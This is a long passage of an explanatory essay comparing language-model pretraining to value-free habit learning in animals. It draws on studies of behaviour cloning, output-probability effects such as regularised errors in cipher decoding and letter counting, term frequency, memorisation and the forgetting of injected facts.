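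Training a system to reproduce recorded actions, with no signal about how well they turned out, is called behaviour cloning. Zhu and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as essentially behaviour cloning, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compare it to the behaviour cloning that roboticists use. A robot arm that learns from recordings of an operator who hesitates before each grasp will learn to hesitate too, even if the operator hesitated only because they were tired. Pretraining copies the writers of the training text in the same way.

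### Isn't imitation just learning from a constant reward?

A serious objection to calling this value-free is that imitation can be seen as reward learning in which everything earns the same reward. Policy gradient methods, which train models using rewards, make a sampled output more or less probable depending on its advantage, meaning how much better it was than the average output in that situation. Zhu and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning is a special case in which the samples come from a fixed dataset instead of the model, and every recorded token has an advantage of exactly 1.

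The algebra is correct. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the policy gradient update for a token that the model has sampled itself:

change in score = η × A × (1 if this is the sampled token, otherwise 0, minus p)

where A is the advantage. If A is 1, this is the next-word update. But consider what A does when it can vary. Starting from a probability of 0.5 with a step size of 1, an advantage of 1 raises the sampled token to 0.73, an advantage of −1 lowers it to 0.27, and an advantage of 0 leaves it alone. The outcome of the action decides which of these happens. When A is always 1, only the first can happen, and A might as well be part of the step size. Zhu and colleagues set it to 1 because they assume that all the recorded actions are correct, and nothing in the training checks this assumption.

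The objection would also erase the distinction between habit theory and value-based learning. Cached values and habit strengths grow identically when every action earns a reward, so if a constant reward were enough to make learning value-based, habit theory's own rule would be value-based too. It makes more sense to call a rule value-free if changing the outcomes but not the actions would leave the learning unchanged.

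Wu and colleagues draw a subtler connection, in which the reward varies. In their version, the model would sample its own answer and get a reward of 1 if it matched the recorded answer and 0 otherwise. Matches would be rare for improbable answers, so each match gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded answer. If p is 0.01, the model produces that answer about once in 100 attempts, and the match counts 100 times as much. On average, this gives the ordinary imitation update. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) applies the same interpretation to each token in pretraining.

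This reward still depends only on agreement with the record, so matching a mistake gets the same reward as matching a correct answer. Because of the weight, the system doesn't maximise even this reward. In the kettle example, a system that always answered "hot" would match the record 70% of the time. One that answered "hot" 70% of the time and "empty" 30% would match it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Next-word training leads to the 70/30 split. Reward learning without the weight would lead to "hot" every time, because the average change in the score of "hot" would be η × 0.4 × p × (1 − p), which stays positive until p reaches 1.

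Wu and colleagues cancel the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token. They argue that the weight makes training unstable when the model gives the recorded answer a low probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 examples with each method. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average score on five sets of maths problems by 2.09 points, and their version by 15.66. The weight matters in practice, but removing it doesn't make the rule sensitive to outcomes, because the training data are still the only standard of success.

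Outcomes can still influence next-word training through the choice of data. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), a model writes solutions to problems, the researchers discard those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary imitation. The paper argues that this approximates a policy gradient with correctness as the reward. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) starts with a reward-training method and simplifies it until its update has the form of imitation on the model's own successful outputs. The update for each remaining token is the same as before, and this value-free rule can teach a model what works only because failures have been kept out of the training set.

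### Copied text and an agent's own actions

Melnikoff and colleagues point out that habits come from an animal's own past active responses, unlike more passive forms of learning such as classical conditioning, where an animal learns that one event predicts another. During pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens but doesn't have to choose one, and the next token in the text is the same whatever the model predicted. Rewriting the loss in terms of the model's own samples doesn't change this. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that the contexts still come from the recorded text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

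Pretraining lacks the runaway loop of a habit system operating alone, in which choosing an action makes it more likely to be chosen again. A model that gives "empty" too high a probability doesn't make the word more common in its training text, and further training on that text will lower the probability. The loop becomes possible only when a model trains on text that it or a similar model has written.

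This weakens the claim that pretraining gives models habits in the psychologist's sense more than it weakens the claim that repetition strengthens outputs. A person could watch somebody else press a lever a thousand times without acquiring any tendency to press it, because watching and pressing are different abilities. In a language model, training adjusts the same probabilities that later determine what the model writes. Learning to expect a token is also learning to produce it, so repetitions in other people's text can strengthen a model's outputs the way an animal's own repetitions strengthen its responses.

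### The writers had goals

People give directions that work and repeat explanations that helped, so how often something appears in text partly reflects how useful it is. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) take this idea furthest in *Beyond Imitation*. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that works backwards from an expert's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. This challenges the view that fine-tuning only teaches a model to imitate. On their account, the fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. They extracted this reward and used it for further training, and the resulting models consistently did better than the originals on instruction-following tests.

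Li and colleagues' result suggests that imitation can pick up something about what the experts were trying to achieve. But the method still infers the rewards only from what the experts did, so if they often made the same mistake, it would have no independent way to identify it as a mistake. Besides, the study used expert demonstrations, whereas much pretraining text comes from people who were not demonstrating anything.

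Value-free habit theory allows for this kind of indirect influence, because habits can grow from actions that an animal first chose for their results. In pretraining, the writers' goals play the part of the goal-directed system. The rule remains value-free in both cases, even though goals influence what gets repeated. But a model's preference for common outputs doesn't show that it ignores usefulness, because common outputs were often useful to somebody. A common output may still not be useful for the current task, as in letter counting, because the people who wrote "30 minutes" weren't counting letters.

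### Learning spreads between contexts

In the table, nothing learned in one row affects another. A real model can't work this way, because most long contexts never occur twice and their rows would stay blank. Instead, it turns each context into a list of numbers, called a context vector, and stores another vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the context vector, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

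The error at each score is still 1 minus p or 0 minus p, whatever kind of network produced the scores, but the correction now changes shared vectors. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) derives the updates for a simplified version of the loss. Under that loss, each token's vector changes by the sum, over all contexts, of the token's error in that context multiplied by the context's vector.

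Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.5 after "The film lasts", and "30" is the next token in the training text. With a step size of 1 and context vectors of length 1, the change to the token's vector raises its score in that context by 0.5. It also raises the score of "30" in every other context whose vector has a positive dot product with that one, and leaves it unchanged where the dot product is 0. If the dot product with the context vector for "The number of letters is" is 0.6, "30" gains 0.3 there too, although the training example involved no counting of letters.

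*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) identifies another way real networks differ from the table. A context vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the scores can't all move independently. The paper proves that under typical conditions, no training step through such an output layer can move the scores in the direction they would move in a table of free scores. The error signal carries over exactly from the table to a real network, but the resulting changes in the scores differ.

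For GPT-4's counting errors, this difference weakens the claim more than the others do. A prompt with a particular list of 29 letters has probably never occurred before. The table would give every number the same probability after such a prompt, so a preference for 30 must come from other contexts rather than from strict repetition in the same one.

A defender of habit theory could define the situation more broadly, as any point in a text where a number is due. Then 30 has been a frequent response in that situation. Animals must also generalise to some extent, because no two trials are exactly alike, but their generalisation has limits. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice became less accurate when white noise replaced one of the familiar sounds, and the dopamine signal for the movement grew, which suggests that their past behaviour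 predicted the movement less well. But the habit rule doesn't determine how broad a situation is. In a language model, the overlap between context vectors determines this, and training produces those vectors.

### From the training rule to what a model does

Researchers have to infer an animal's learning rule from its behaviour and its brain, but they know a language model's training rule because people wrote it. This knowledge can blur the distinction that Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) draw in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* between the problem a system has to solve and the procedure it uses to solve it. A language model's problem is mainly to predict the next token, but nobody specifies its procedure in advance. Ku and colleagues also point out that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events a text describes. A value-free rule might therefore produce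 a model that works out the answer to a sum, if that is the best way to predict what comes next.

For instance, two networks could learn from lists that all happen to contain 10, 20 or 30 letters. One might learn to count the letters, while the other learns to estimate the length and give the nearest number that is common in the training text. They would make the same predictions on that text and receive the same corrections. Their answers would differ only on a list of another length, such as 29 letters.

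## How much does accuracy depend on the probability of the correct answer?

GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the probability of the correct answer. On five tasks with a fixed rule, its accuracy was 9 to 81 percentage points lower when the correct answer was unlikely text than when it was likely text. According to Ku and colleagues, when GPT-4 was asked to count letters, it gave the right number 97% of the time when that number was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. These results look more like estimating the length and giving a nearby common number than like counting. GPT-4 was probably doing something in between, though, because a network that gave only common numbers would never have answered 29.

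The results come from a 2023 preprint in which McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 on eleven tasks. They chose tasks that the models would sometimes get wrong, because a perfect score can't show what makes mistakes more likely.

### Making likely and unlikely answers

The researchers needed sentences that differed in probability and in as little else as possible. They started with news articles that Global Voices, an online news service, had published in June 2023, recently enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They then used GPT-2 to rank the sentences by their most surprising word and, starting with the least surprising, took the first 100 suitable ones as the high-probability set.

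The researchers made the medium-probability set by using RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, to replace words in these sentences one at a time. Each replacement had to be unlikely in its place, but not so unlikely that it would probably break the grammar, and had to have as many characters as the original word. They generated about 20 versions of each sentence and picked the most surprising one that was still grammatical. They made the low-probability set by shuffling the words of the medium-probability sentences, keeping the first and last words in place.

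| Set | Example | Average log probability (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? | −58.4 |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? | −86.3 |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | −144.5 |

A log probability closer to zero means a more likely sentence. Sentences in every set averaged 19.7 tokens. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-2 gave a typical token a probability of about 5% in the high set, 1.3% in the medium set and 0.07% in the low set.

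The researchers kept the number of tokens equal because rare words often split into more tokens than common ones. Otherwise, a model might do worse on unlikely sentences just because it had more tokens to write. They also checked the inputs and found that the three sets of coded messages were almost equally long and almost equally improbable, since coded text looks like gibberish whatever it says. The sets therefore differed mainly in how probable their answers were.

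When asked to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%. This suggests that the several tasks involving individual letters are not unfair to these models, even though they read whole tokens.

The sentences in the low-probability set are ungrammatical as well as unlikely, so comparing the high- and low-probability sets can't separate the effect of odd words from the effect of scrambled order.

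### Accuracy on likely and unlikely answers

One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Another was to turn Pig Latin back into English. Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The models also had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, and join the first letters of seven words to form an acronym.

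| Task | GPT-4 accuracy, likely answers | GPT-4 accuracy, unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing word order | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |

Each figure for the first four tasks comes from 100 sentences and has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so the gaps are much too large to be chance. Except in article swapping, the effect of output probability also remained significant for both models after the researchers controlled for input probability and, where it varied, text length.

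Reversing a list of words is perhaps the most surprising case, because it requires no spelling or arithmetic. GPT-4 could clearly do it, since it reversed 97% of the ordinary sentences correctly, and the same procedure works for any list. But when one answer should have begun "True, not was totally he pleased", GPT-4 wrote "True, not was he totally pleased", swapping two words into a more normal English order.

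The acronym task had the smallest gap in accuracy. Its answers were all real words, ranging from common ones such as STOPPED to rare ones such as GAMELIN. GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to how common the answer was, with 39% accuracy on common words and 18% on rare ones.

Article swapping has the largest gap, at 81 points, but it is the hardest to interpret. Swapping a few articles leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so an unlikely answer always comes with an unlikely question, and the statistical analysis couldn't separate their effects. The researchers therefore tested four versions of the task using ordinary sentences. GPT-4 scored 83% and 62% when the correct answer was normal English, and 57% and 5% when the question was normal English and the answer was not. This suggests that the answer's probability matters more than the question's. But 62% and 57% are close, and the direction of the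 swap clearly matters too, so the 81-point gap may overstate the effect of the answer's probability.

In the counting task, size could also explain differences in accuracy, since large numbers are rarer than small ones and longer lists are harder to count. The researchers found twelve numbers that were at least twice as common as each of the two numbers below and the two above: the multiples of 10 from 20 to 100, plus 45, 75 and 95. They compared accuracy on these numbers with accuracy on their neighbours. For example, the neighbours of 30 are 28, 29, 31 and 32, which also average 30, so size can't explain a difference. Both models were much more accurate on the common numbers.

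These experiments measure two kinds of commonness. The researchers estimated exposure counts for the numbers from web text. The news sentences were new, so most had probably never occurred in the training text, and repetition of whole sentences can't explain why they were easier to produce. If repetition is responsible, it must be repetition of smaller units, such as words, short phrases and grammatical patterns. In value-free habit theory, a response that has never occurred has zero strength, so anyone applying the theory here has to treat each token or short phrase as the response, not the sentence.

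### Other models, and newer ones

The effect also appears outside GPT models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the tests. Across five models and the five tasks in the table above, output probability had a significant effect in all but two cases. Gemini 1.0 decoded no rot-13 messages at any level of probability, so its accuracy did not vary, and Claude 3 showed no significant effect on acronyms. In the counting task, accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number more closely than the number's size for every model except Llama 3.

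All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. A limited search in October 2026 found no replication on models from 2025 or 2026 answering without extended reasoning. Ku and colleagues repeat the GPT-4 figures in their 2025 paper without adding measurements. Models have improved a great deal, so the percentages don't show how often a current model would make these mistakes. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some answers are harder for models to produce than others, not impossible. They also noticed that GPT-4 reversed word order much better through its chat website than through the API used in the main tests.

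The experiments mostly used basic prompting, which means asking for the answer without asking the model to work through the problem first. Asking for intermediate steps raised accuracy in decoding, but likely sentences were still easier to decode than unlikely ones.

The probability estimates have limits too, because they came from GPT-2, which wasn't one of the tested models, and the researchers had no access to the tested models' training text. Random errors in GPT-2's estimates would tend to hide a relationship with accuracy, so they are unlikely to have created this one.

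### Which wrong answers appear

Models may get unlikely answers wrong because they replace them with more likely text, or because unlikely answers are harder to produce, with errors that don't favor likely text. Low accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, the researchers took the high-probability sentences and changed one word in each by hand to a grammatical but implausible word, at most two single-letter edits away from the original. For example, "Well, if they don't come, so be it" became "Well, if they don't code, so be it". They encoded the altered sentences in rot-13 and asked the models to decode them.

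GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original sentence more often than the correct, altered one. GPT-4 made regularised errors, in which a similar but more likely word replaces the correct one. It decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and turned "otters" into "others", "beige" into "big" and "chanted" into "changed".

Wrong answers are more informative than low accuracy because they show which response intruded. In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". A program that decoded each letter separately and sometimes made random errors would write "owb" or "owk" as often as "own". Only one of the 25 possible wrong final letters gives "own". An accuracy score counts all three as the same failure. Action slips in people, such as driving to an old address, are informative for a similar reason.

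Regularised errors also show that the model used the question at least in part. GPT-4 decoded the rest of the sentence about the bridge correctly, so the coded message must have guided most of its answer. It wrote the common word where the message contained one that was less likely in ordinary English.

However, correcting an apparent typing mistake can be sensible, and "their owl" looks like one. McCoy and colleagues accept that this tendency is useful in some settings, and they expect that people would make similar errors, although they didn't test people. In earlier experiments by Gibson and colleagues, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. The errors show that likely words replace correct but less likely ones, but not whether this happens through something like habit or through a reasonable guess about what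 the message said.

#### Errors that word frequency doesn't explain

Some mistakes don't replace the correct answer with a more probable one. GPT-4 decoded an ordinary question about the independent filmmaking scene in Indonesia as one about the "impending" filmmaking scene in "Indianapolis". "Impending filmmaking" is not a more likely phrase than "independent filmmaking", so some errors must have another cause.

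Other errors seem to come from the instructions. When decoding rot-2, a cipher that shifts letters by two places, a model began a sentence with "This decryption was engineered" instead of "This decision was influenced". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision" in ordinary text, but the prompt was about decoding a cipher, which makes words about ciphers more likely to follow. The relevant probability here is probability given the context, not output probability. This is compatible with habit theory, because habit strength also belongs to a response in a particular situation. But it means a list of common words isn't enough to predict which wrong answer the model will give.

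#### Famous quotations

With rare ciphers, the answers often had almost nothing to do with the message. GPT-4's answers for rot-10 were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Many were recognisable sayings or quotations. One sentence about a doctor of humanities became the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Other answers began with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" or "We are what we repeatedly do".

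In these cases, the model could extract so little from the coded text that nearly any sentence was possible, and it wrote a familiar one. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, which makes a model rely on what is generally probable. Miller and colleagues' habit model would predict something similar, because its arbiter gives more weight to habit when the goal-directed system can't distinguish between the options. Unlike the news sentences, famous quotations also occur word for word many times in ordinary text, so the model may produce them because of their exposure counts, their output probability or both.

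GPT-4 rated such questions as easy even after answering them incorrectly. The researchers collected 15 wrong answers from its chat version, five each from counting 29 letters, swapping articles in scrambled sentences and decoding rot-10. After each wrong answer, they asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and every rating was 1. But these ratings are weak evidence about what the model could detect. It explained one rating by stating that counting characters is straightforward for a computer program, which may describe computers in general rather than GPT-4.

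### When the task itself is rare

Ciphers are also useful for studying task frequency. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that the complexity of a shift cipher depends on how far it moves each letter, while its frequency in internet text follows a different pattern. The most common shifts in C4 are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example for a tutorial, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

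McCoy and colleagues tested every shift from 1 to 25 on the high-probability sentences. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Its accuracy was below 3% for every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. A person who had learned the general method from shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with 2. Accuracy didn't match frequency perfectly, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mixture of documents from C4. Among the later models, Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it used a more general method, but its accuracy still jumped at 13.

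The sorting task includes a useful control.

| Order | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 76% | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 15% | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 66% | 82% |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 58% | 80% |

Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and both models were much better at sorting alphabetically. Both models sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, and mentions of those two orders are similarly common. This suggests that the difficulty of sorting backwards doesn't by itself explain the gap in alphabetical sorting. The counts are only a rough measure of practice, because they cover phrases such as "in alphabetical order" and miss the many sorted lists that appear without such a phrase.

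Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

- GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words but only 3% from the second letters, even though the correct answers were the same words.
- It scored 33% at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. It scored 0% at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, a formula with no common use. When the researchers matched the answers instead of the inputs, it scored 44% and 0%.
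- It put 42% of sentences into the most common variant of Pig Latin correctly, compared with 23% for a rare variant. The variants differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel.

The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy on the temperature formula. Both models applied the formula more accurately when the prompt mentioned that it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, although the prompt stated the formula either way. The familiar setting may have helped to call up a practised response, as a cue does for a habit. But accuracy also rose, by a smaller amount, when the researchers added a sentence saying only that the task was to return an answer based on an input.

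The effect of task frequency is weaker evidence for habit theory than the effect of output probability, because almost any learner does better at what it has practised. A person can fail at an unfamiliar cipher without a habit getting in the way. Regularised errors are closer to what the theory describes, because a common response competes with the correct one.

### Unfamiliar questions matter less than unfamiliar answers

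If models simply had trouble with unusual text, they should do badly whether it appeared in the question or in the answer. To test this, the researchers ran three of the tasks in the opposite direction, giving the models likely and unlikely English sentences to convert into rot-13, Pig Latin or reversed word order.

Input probability had a much weaker effect. GPT-4 encoded 21% of the likely sentences correctly in rot-13 and 11% of the unlikely ones. There was no significant effect in reversal or Pig Latin, or in acronyms when the researchers varied how common the input words were. In counting, the effects were mostly tiny and went in both directions. GPT-4 counted emojis slightly more accurately than letters, although emojis are much rarer in text.

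Birthdays were the one major exception. GPT-4 gave the correct date of birth 99% of the time for public figures with at least 2,000 mentions in a large sample of C4, and 23% of the time for those with 5 to 19 mentions. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must have learned each one separately, and it had far more opportunities to do so for famous people.

McCoy and colleagues also compare encoding with decoding in rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 got 51% of likely sentences right when decoding, where the answer is English, and 21% when encoding, where the answer is gibberish. They conclude that the probability of the output affects accuracy more than the probability of the input.

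But length could explain this difference just as well. The English sentences average 19.7 tokens and their coded versions 46.4, so a model has to write more than twice as much when encoding as when decoding. If every token carried the same independent risk of error, GPT-4's 51% accuracy at decoding would become 0.51^(46.4/19.7), or about 20%, at encoding, which is almost exactly what it scored. The same calculation for GPT-3.5, which decoded 21% correctly, gives about 3%, and it encoded 2% correctly.

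Reversing a sentence is a cleaner comparison because it hardly changes the number of tokens. GPT-4 scored 97% when turning a reversed sentence into a normal one and 86% when doing the opposite. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 74% and 46%. The asymmetry therefore remains when length is nearly equal, at least for this task.

In habit theory, too, outputs matter more than inputs, because it is a theory about responses. But the weak effect of inputs is hard to explain if each input counts as a separate situation. The models should then have done much better with familiar inputs, as they did with birthdays. In most of the fixed-rule tasks they didn't, and they favoured likely outputs even after coded messages they had almost certainly never seen. As with GPT-4's counting errors, the situation therefore has to be defined more broadly, for example as being asked to decode a message. Otherwise, the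 preference for likely text isn't tied to particular situations in the way a habit is.

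## Does more repetition in the training text cause stronger outputs?

Repetition causes stronger outputs. When researchers add copies of a text to a model's training data, the model becomes more likely to reproduce it, and when they remove the documents about a fact, the model answers questions about that fact less accurately. But the number of repetitions alone doesn't reliably predict the size of the effect. The same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus, and copies that appear only early in training may have no measurable effect by the end.

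The evidence comes from models with public training text, most of them small by current standards. Outsiders can't use GPT-4 to answer the question because they can't inspect its training text or retrain it.

### Counting what a model has read

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked three models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" All three were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs there. They compared accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth. The largest model, GPT-J, gave these results when the prompt included two solved examples.

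| Task | Average accuracy | Gap when ranked by how common the first number is | Gap when ranked by how often the first number occurs near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |

Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the model had plenty of exposure to all of them.

Adding examples to the prompt usually widened the gap. In a harder version of the addition task, the prompt had "#" in place of "plus", and the model had to work out its meaning from the examples. Going from two examples to sixteen raised average accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2%, but it also widened the gap between questions whose first number and answer often occur together and questions where they rarely do, from 28.3 to 49.9 points. Converting decades to years was an exception, because the model only has to add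 a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J scored 99.6% and the gap disappeared. A frequency effect may vanish once a model has a reliable rule, although a score of 99.6% also leaves almost no room for a gap.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. An obvious alternative explanation is that common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by (10 is easier than 37). McCoy and colleagues addressed this problem in their counting task by comparing 30 with its neighbours. Without such a comparison, nobody can attribute a gap of 78 points to frequency alone.

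Accuracy on factual questions follows a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. The counts are noisy. Of 300 documents the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

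The number of documents that mention the answer also predicted accuracy overall, but not for questions whose subject and answer occur together fewer than five times. Frequent mentions of Florence in the training text don't seem to help a model with an obscure question about Florence, so accuracy on factual questions depends on how often the subject and the answer occur together. This result fits habit theory, which ties each response to a situation, better than the letter-counting result does.

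The document counts were also similar across different collections of web text, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for the four largest. This makes it more reasonable that McCoy and colleagues used C4 as a stand-in for GPT-4's training text.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of exact repetition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from the Pile and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They sampled 1,000 passages of each length at each level of duplication, from 2 copies to about 900. The fraction that the models reproduced rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies.

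Some text, such as a run of consecutive numbers, is easy to continue without having seen it. The researchers therefore gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had been trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Prompts that included more of the original context also produced more of the learned response. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

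Frequency matters for grammar too. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) expected models to rely on overlap with their training text in tasks that need functional knowledge, the ability to use language to get things right about the world. By changing the words in test items, they found that models also rely on this overlap, to a lesser extent, in tasks that need only formal knowledge of the language. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) compares grammatical sentences that contain more or less common words. Every pretrained-only model in the study gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words.

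Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, took 25.7 billion tokens from the training mixture of the language model OLMo-7B and counted short phrases that end in the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. A low count was their best predictor of how much the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one changed between 83 billion and 2,457 billion tokens of training. It accounted for about 2% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained (partial R² of about 0.021). The model had probably learned many of the common answers before that period began, which would leave the rare ones with more to gain. The 2% is therefore not an estimate of how much frequency matters for accuracy.

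### Common things are easier for other reasons

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that knowledge is distributed very unevenly in web text, and that most of it appears infrequently. Frequently discussed subjects also appear in more varied contexts, may be simpler, and somebody has usually explained them well. Florence, for example, appears in guidebooks, histories and school essays. One clear sentence saying that Dante was born there may teach a model more about his birthplace than a thousand passing mentions of the city.

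Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare things are harder in themselves. On one of their two question sets, people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, so the rare questions are probably not harder. This result doesn't show whether common facts benefit from repetition or from better and more varied explanations.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4. A second model, trained on what was left, did much worse on questions that had originally had many supporting documents. The deletions made little difference on questions that had few, which the first model already answered poorly. Something in the deleted documents was clearly responsible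 for the correct answers. But deleting 10,000 documents removes good explanations and variety along with the repetition, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, changed the frequency of words while keeping the amount of training fixed. They measured the mismatch between a training corpus and a test as

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

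where Q(w) is a word's share of the test, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and the sum covers all the words in the test. If every one of these words became twice as common in the corpus, the mismatch would fall by one bit.

Researchers ranked the documents in a web corpus called DCLM by how much each one added to the mismatch with seven tests. They then trained models from scratch on 70 billion tokens from the 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of documents that added least. Accuracy on the seven tests rose almost linearly as the mismatch fell (r = −0.997), by about 14 percentage points per bit. Four other tests showed no such trend, so the selected text wasn't just better in general. But documents that share a test's vocabulary probably also share its subjects and style, which could explain the gains.

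### What a single exposure does

Invented facts avoid most of these problems, because the model can't have been trained on them before. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo on the usual text. Every 100 training steps, they inserted short passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, some in ten paraphrases and some only once.

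The log probability of the key words jumped after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. With repeated exposures, each gain built on what remained of the earlier ones, so the probability rose in a sawtooth pattern. The gain was largest the first time the model trained on a passage, as expected under a learning rule driven by prediction error.

Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by the fraction of the total gain that remained:

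fraction kept = (log probability now − log probability before the first exposure) ÷ (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure)

If the log probability was −8 before the first exposure, reached −4 after the last one, and has since dropped to −7, the model has kept a quarter of its gain. In the experiments, forgetting followed a power law in the number of further training steps. Identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end of the run the probability was similar for both.

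If a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before the next exposure, the gains can't accumulate. Chang and colleagues use this pattern of gain and forgetting to explain why models do badly on rare facts. On their account, a model may never learn a fact even if it appears 50 times in a huge corpus, because the model loses the effect of each appearance before the next one.

Value-free habit theory, by contrast, predicts that 50 widely spaced repetitions strengthen a response as much as 50 in a row, because its rule leaves the response unchanged until its situation recurs. Language models probably forget between repetitions because their contexts share vectors. The recency effect that Giesen and colleagues found in people is closer to this forgetting than to the theory's prediction.

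The effect of an exposure also depends on the model. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version. Models already trained on more text didn't gain more than those trained on less.

### The same number of copies, in different places

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into a training corpus, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts that appeared 256 times were therefore no simpler or better explained, on average, than texts that never appeared. The researchers also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

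More copies led to stronger memory in nearly all the tests. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, even one copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the question sets. Larger models needed fewer copies. Because the number of copies was random, these results are good evidence that repetition itself strengthens outputs.

Much of what the models learned was tied to the original wording. When the prompt contained most of a biography, a model with 8 billion parameters could supply the missing detail almost every time after training on only 16 copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, accuracy was much lower. Some models were also trained on multiple-choice versions of WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions. When tested in the fill-in form, they became less accurate as the number of training copies rose. They had apparently learned a response to one format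 that interfered with answering in the other, as a habit might.

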